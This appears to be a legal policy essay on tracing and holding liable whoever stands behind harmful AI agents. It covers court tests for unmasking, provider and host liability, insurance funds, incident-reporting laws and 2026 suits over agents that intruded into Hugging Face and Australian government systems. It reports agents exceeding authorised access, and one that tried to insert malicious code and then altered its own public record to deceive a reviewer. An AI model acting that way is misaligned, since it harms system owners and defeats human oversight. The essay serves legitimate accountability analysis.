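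Before unmasking an anonymous speaker, New Jersey courts apply a test from *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), in which a software company wanted Yahoo to identify critics on a message board. The plaintiff must try to notify the speaker, for instance by posting on the same board, and allow time for an objection. The plaintiff must also quote the exact statements, state a valid legal claim and produce some evidence for each element. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need to identify the speaker against the right to speak anonymously. The company failed to unmask one critic because it had not shown that the posts harmed it. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court dropped the final weighing but required enough evidence for the claim to survive a motion for summary judgment. Other states use one of these tests or a variant.

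The dentist can probably pass with her billing records and proof that patients left. Giving notice is harder, because a message on the agent's blog may reach the agent but not the operator. It may also lead the agent to alter the evidence. In July 2026, an agent in a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. After a human reviewer challenged it, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The dentist should have someone independent archive the post before she gives notice.

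The operator could object that *Dendrite* protects anonymous speech, and the dentist could answer that a program wrote the post. Her answer is somewhat persuasive if the operator never saw the words. But the judge doesn't yet know whether the operator dictated them, so applying the full *Dendrite* test seems safer. Flooding a website with requests is not speech, so a company whose website an agent has flooded should face a less demanding test.

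Once the dentist has the operator's name, she must still prove fault. A private person generally must show at least negligence, such as leaving an agent unsupervised after it had already insulted people. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is much harder if the defendant never read it. The operator's instructions to the agent would be the best evidence. If the Stored Communications Act covers prompts, as Pfefferkorn argues, a model provider may give a private plaintiff the customer's name but generally not the prompts. The dentist would have to demand them from the operator, who may have deleted them.

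If the trail ends at a stolen account or a privately run model, the court will eventually dismiss the case.

### The model provider or developer

The companies behind a model are easier to find than most operators, have more money and can change how the model behaves. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes holding them more responsible the less control the user has. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest two levels, and developers would bear much more at the highest. The proposal is based on British law on self-driving cars, which shifts responsibility from the person inside to the companies that built the vehicle or its software.

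In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, needs only targeted changes. One change would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help victims because US manufacturers are generally liable for such defects even if they were careful.

Both proposals still require the victim to know which company to sue. A self-driving car can be traced by its badge and number plate, but the dentist has only a blog post that any of several models could have written. California's Supreme Court relaxed this requirement once, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), for women whose mothers had taken the drug DES. It let a plaintiff who could not identify the manufacturer sue several, each liable in proportion to its market share. The pills were practically interchangeable, but models differ in their safeguards,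 so under this rule a careful provider would have to pay for harm caused by a careless provider's customers.

If several companies' agents contributed to a harm, Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility, unless that developer can show otherwise. The victim would not have to prove how the agents interacted, but someone would first have to identify the coordinating agent.

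Developers can fairly object that the operator may have intended the harm. If providers had to pay for every crime their customers committed, they would raise prices and refuse many harmless uses. A Florida lawsuit is testing how far a developer is liable for what its users do. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state pleads negligence and strict liability, among other claims, and cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by a man accused of a mass shooting.

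A narrower rule would make the provider pay only when it can't identify the customer. Suppose a provider has a million customers, whose agents cause 100 harms a year, averaging $50,000 each. Without identity checks, it might owe up to $5 million. If checks cost $2 per customer and identify the customer behind 70 of the 100 harms, it would pay $2 million for the checks and $1.5 million for the remaining harms, saving $1.5 million. If it had to pay for every harm whether or not it identified the customer, checks would save it money only when it could recover the payment from the customer.

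The rule could backfire if the provider's own log is the only proof that its model was involved, because deleting the log would then be cheaper than checking identities. A court could remove that incentive by ruling against a provider that failed to keep required records. That remedy would not work for an open-weight model run on a private computer, so stricter liability for hosted models may push some evasive operators to run open-weight models themselves.

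### The host or platform

A blog host can remove a post and has at least an email address for whoever published it. In the United States, however, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents a host from being treated as the publisher or speaker of content that somebody else provides. A person harmed by the post can subpoena the host for records but can't ordinarily make it pay. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a defamation judgment against the author of reviews on Yelp, but California's Supreme Court overturned an order requiring the site to remove them.

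A model provider has a weaker claim to this immunity, because the immunity does not cover content that a company helped to create, and the provider's model composed the text. A plaintiff who overcomes the immunity must still prove liability. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT's warnings and the circumstances gave the statement's only reader no reason to take it as fact. Readers of the dentist's post would not see such warnings.

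Defenders of Section 230 usually argue that hosts facing lawsuits would remove anything that drew a complaint, including true accusations against powerful people. That risk is real, but full immunity also gives hosts no legal reason to know who their customers are. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts keep their immunity only if they act quickly once they know that content is illegal. This encourages hosts to remove content but does little to encourage them to identify their customers.

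Under England's Defamation Act 2013, if the victim can't identify who wrote a post and sends a proper complaint, the website keeps its special defence only by following a fixed procedure. It must forward the complaint to the author within 48 hours. The author then has about five days to agree to removal or supply a name and postal address. If the author does neither, the website must take the post down within another 48 hours. An author who supplies details may forbid the website to pass them on, and the victim then needs a court order to get them.

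The website therefore has good reason to keep a working contact for every author, and a critic willing to defend a post can keep it online. However, an agent could answer the email by itself with an invented name. The rules let a website disregard obviously false details but do not require it to check the rest.

### The registered keeper

Traffic law often places duties or liability on a vehicle's keeper, the person responsible for it, when nobody knows who was driving. British police can require the keeper to name the driver, and refusing is an offence. Keepers have a defence if they did not know and could not reasonably have found out. In England and Wales, whoever runs a private car park can claim an unpaid charge from the keeper if they do not know the driver's name and address. German law makes the keeper liable, up to a statutory limit, for injuries and damage the vehicle causes, though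 normally not if a thief was driving.

For an agent, the nearest equivalent of a keeper is the holder of the account that pays for it. If a company's staff share one account, the dentist would no longer have to prove which employee gave the instructions. The company would have to name the employee or pay, so it would have a reason to keep a list of who ran which agent.

An account holder whose credentials were stolen would object that this reverses the burden of proof. The objection is serious because such theft is common, and an exception for theft helps only those who can prove it. The size of the penalty also matters, because an innocent person can recover from an undeserved parking charge much more easily than from a judgment for destroying a dentist's practice. A duty to name the user, with a modest penalty for refusing, seems fairer than full liability.

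Keeper liability also depends on a register entry or an account, so it doesn't help a victim who has found neither. It makes it easier to hold a person liable once the account is known, but tracing the agent to an account remains as hard as before.

### Insurance and a fund for untraced agents

A pedestrian injured by a hit-and-run driver in Britain can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB). Every motor insurer must belong to it and contribute to its costs, so insured drivers ultimately pay for uninsured and untraced ones. The pedestrian must still show that a vehicle caused the injury and that its driver was at fault. The MIB pays for property damage by untraced drivers only in limited circumstances, which makes it harder for people to damage their own cars and blame someone else.

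Interface also recommends insurance for agents, under which the insurer pays the victim promptly and then seeks the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. Compulsory insurance alone would leave out the victims of unidentified operators. A fund like the MIB would cover them, at a low cost per customer if the harms were few. For example, if there were two million insured accounts and 1,000 claims a year averaging £4,000, each account would contribute £2 a year.

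To claim from the fund, the dentist would have to prove that the post came from an agent, though she would not have to name the operator. In a hit-and-run, broken glass and a fractured leg are good evidence that a car was involved, but a person could have written the same post. Fraud would also be easier, since claimants could direct an agent to attack their own website and report it as a stranger's attack. The fund could start by covering only direct financial losses, which are easier to verify than damage to reputation, but that would exclude much of the dentist's harm.

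Insurers might also refuse the largest risks. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a statement in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A fund could cap what it pays per incident and still compensate most victims, because losses like the dentist's are far smaller than those from a catastrophe.

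Its effect on identification depends on who pays. Suppose providers finance the fund according to market share, and a provider with a share $s$ also has to cover harm by its own identified customers. For a loss $L$, it pays

$$sL\ \text{ if nobody finds the operator,}\qquad L\ \text{ if the operator is its own customer.}$$

With $s=0.2$ and $L=£50{,}000$, a provider that searches its own logs could raise its bill from £10,000 to £50,000. Each provider therefore gains by staying silent, although the industry as a whole does not. The fund could correct this by charging the full claim to any provider that ignores a tracing request. Once paid, the victim would have even less reason than the provider to pursue the operator, so the fund should also investigate and recover what it can.

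### Duties to disclose one's own incidents

In three of the five 2026 cases described earlier, the company that ran the agent identified itself. Several laws require developers to report certain incidents, though each has a high threshold:

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
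| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
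| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |

Under SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Article 73 will have little effect until the EU's rules for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) also describes three pending US federal proposals. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would help victims more directly than a report to a regulator. Most of that bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

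None of the four existing rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the access to its Medicare statistics portal. SB 53 was in force, but the access injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act had not taken effect. Article 73 covers high-risk systems in the EU, and Article 55 probably doesn't cover an internal research model whose only known victims were outside the EU. The four rules also require developers to report to public authorities in California, New York or the EU, but not to notify the victim. Data breach laws commonly impose duties on the organisation that held the data, which in this case did not know about the access.

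A broader rule would have helped somewhat. Information Age compiled a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. They show that the agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Canberra time, and that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September.

| Deadline counted from 12 August | Latest date for notice | Days sooner than the actual notice |
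|---|---|---:|
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

Neither deadline shortens the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the access. A duty that begins with discovery may discourage a company from looking for intrusions. Anthropic found three intrusions of its own only by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's July disclosure, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The earliest dated from April, and none of the three organisations had noticed. A law could require such reviews at fixed intervals, or start the deadline when a competent developer should have noticed the intrusion.

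The wording of the disclosure threshold matters as much as the deadline. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI judged a fourth incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, too minor to meet its own disclosure criterion because it "seemed consistent with public access". Information Age reports that the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public medical data there. If that is right, a rule that counts only successful attempts can exclude failed ones that the victim would want to know about.

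The law should also specify where the notice goes. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the Prime Minister's office did not learn of it until nine days later.

Australia has not yet made such a rule. In November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. The review tells the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so the title of Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is too strong. The recommendations create no duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government is also weighing a "failure to prevent" offence. Under offences of this type, a company is usually guilty if someone acting for it does wrong, unless it had taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would therefore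 not have to show that anyone at the company intended an intrusion.

Reporting duties would mainly bind large developers. MJ Rathbun's operator would not have met their thresholds, and an evasive operator would not report anyway.

### Lawsuits and inquiries over the 2026 incidents

In the main lawsuits, the agents' operator is already known, but the plaintiffs still have much to prove. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law by accessing Hugging Face's computers "knowingly and without permission".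 OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The word "knowingly" may be LASST's greatest difficulty. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* notes that computer misuse laws assume a human intruder acting with intent. LASST relies on AB 316, California's ban on the defence that the AI acted autonomously. But LASST must still prove knowledge, and OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The alerts that OpenAI's staff saw before the intrusion may therefore become important evidence. LASST may also have to show it is entitled to sue, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers rather than LASST's.

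California's own case avoids part of this problem. On 16 November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging that it tested dangerous models carelessly and misled the public about its safeguards. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. The defendants include "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add people or companies it identifies later.

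OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint as reported by Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the incidents may not have harmed outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

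No court has ruled on the state's allegations. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published.

The state complains that its subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If an attorney general has trouble getting records from a known operator, a private victim with a John Doe complaint can expect more trouble.

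California wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. The court could instead count misleading statements or misled customers, which might make the total much higher. None of these remedies would directly compensate an organisation for the cost of repairing the damage an agent caused.

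Also in November, Platkin LLP filed a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on behalf of Public Citizen and three other groups. The complaint seeks an injunction and includes the Philadelphia tip and the Australian access among its examples. Because the groups are challenging how the whole industry develops AI, they need to show much less about who ran any particular agent.

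In Australia, inquiries have produced more information than lawsuits. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary committee in October, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The emails behind Information Age's timeline became public because Senator Fatima Payman requested them. The government reviewed its own response but has not published the findings. The review's title in PM&C's *Terms of Reference* refers to "Australian Government arrangements" for such an incident. OpenAI's conduct remains largely a matter for the parliamentary committee and for the AI safety legislation the government plans for 2027.
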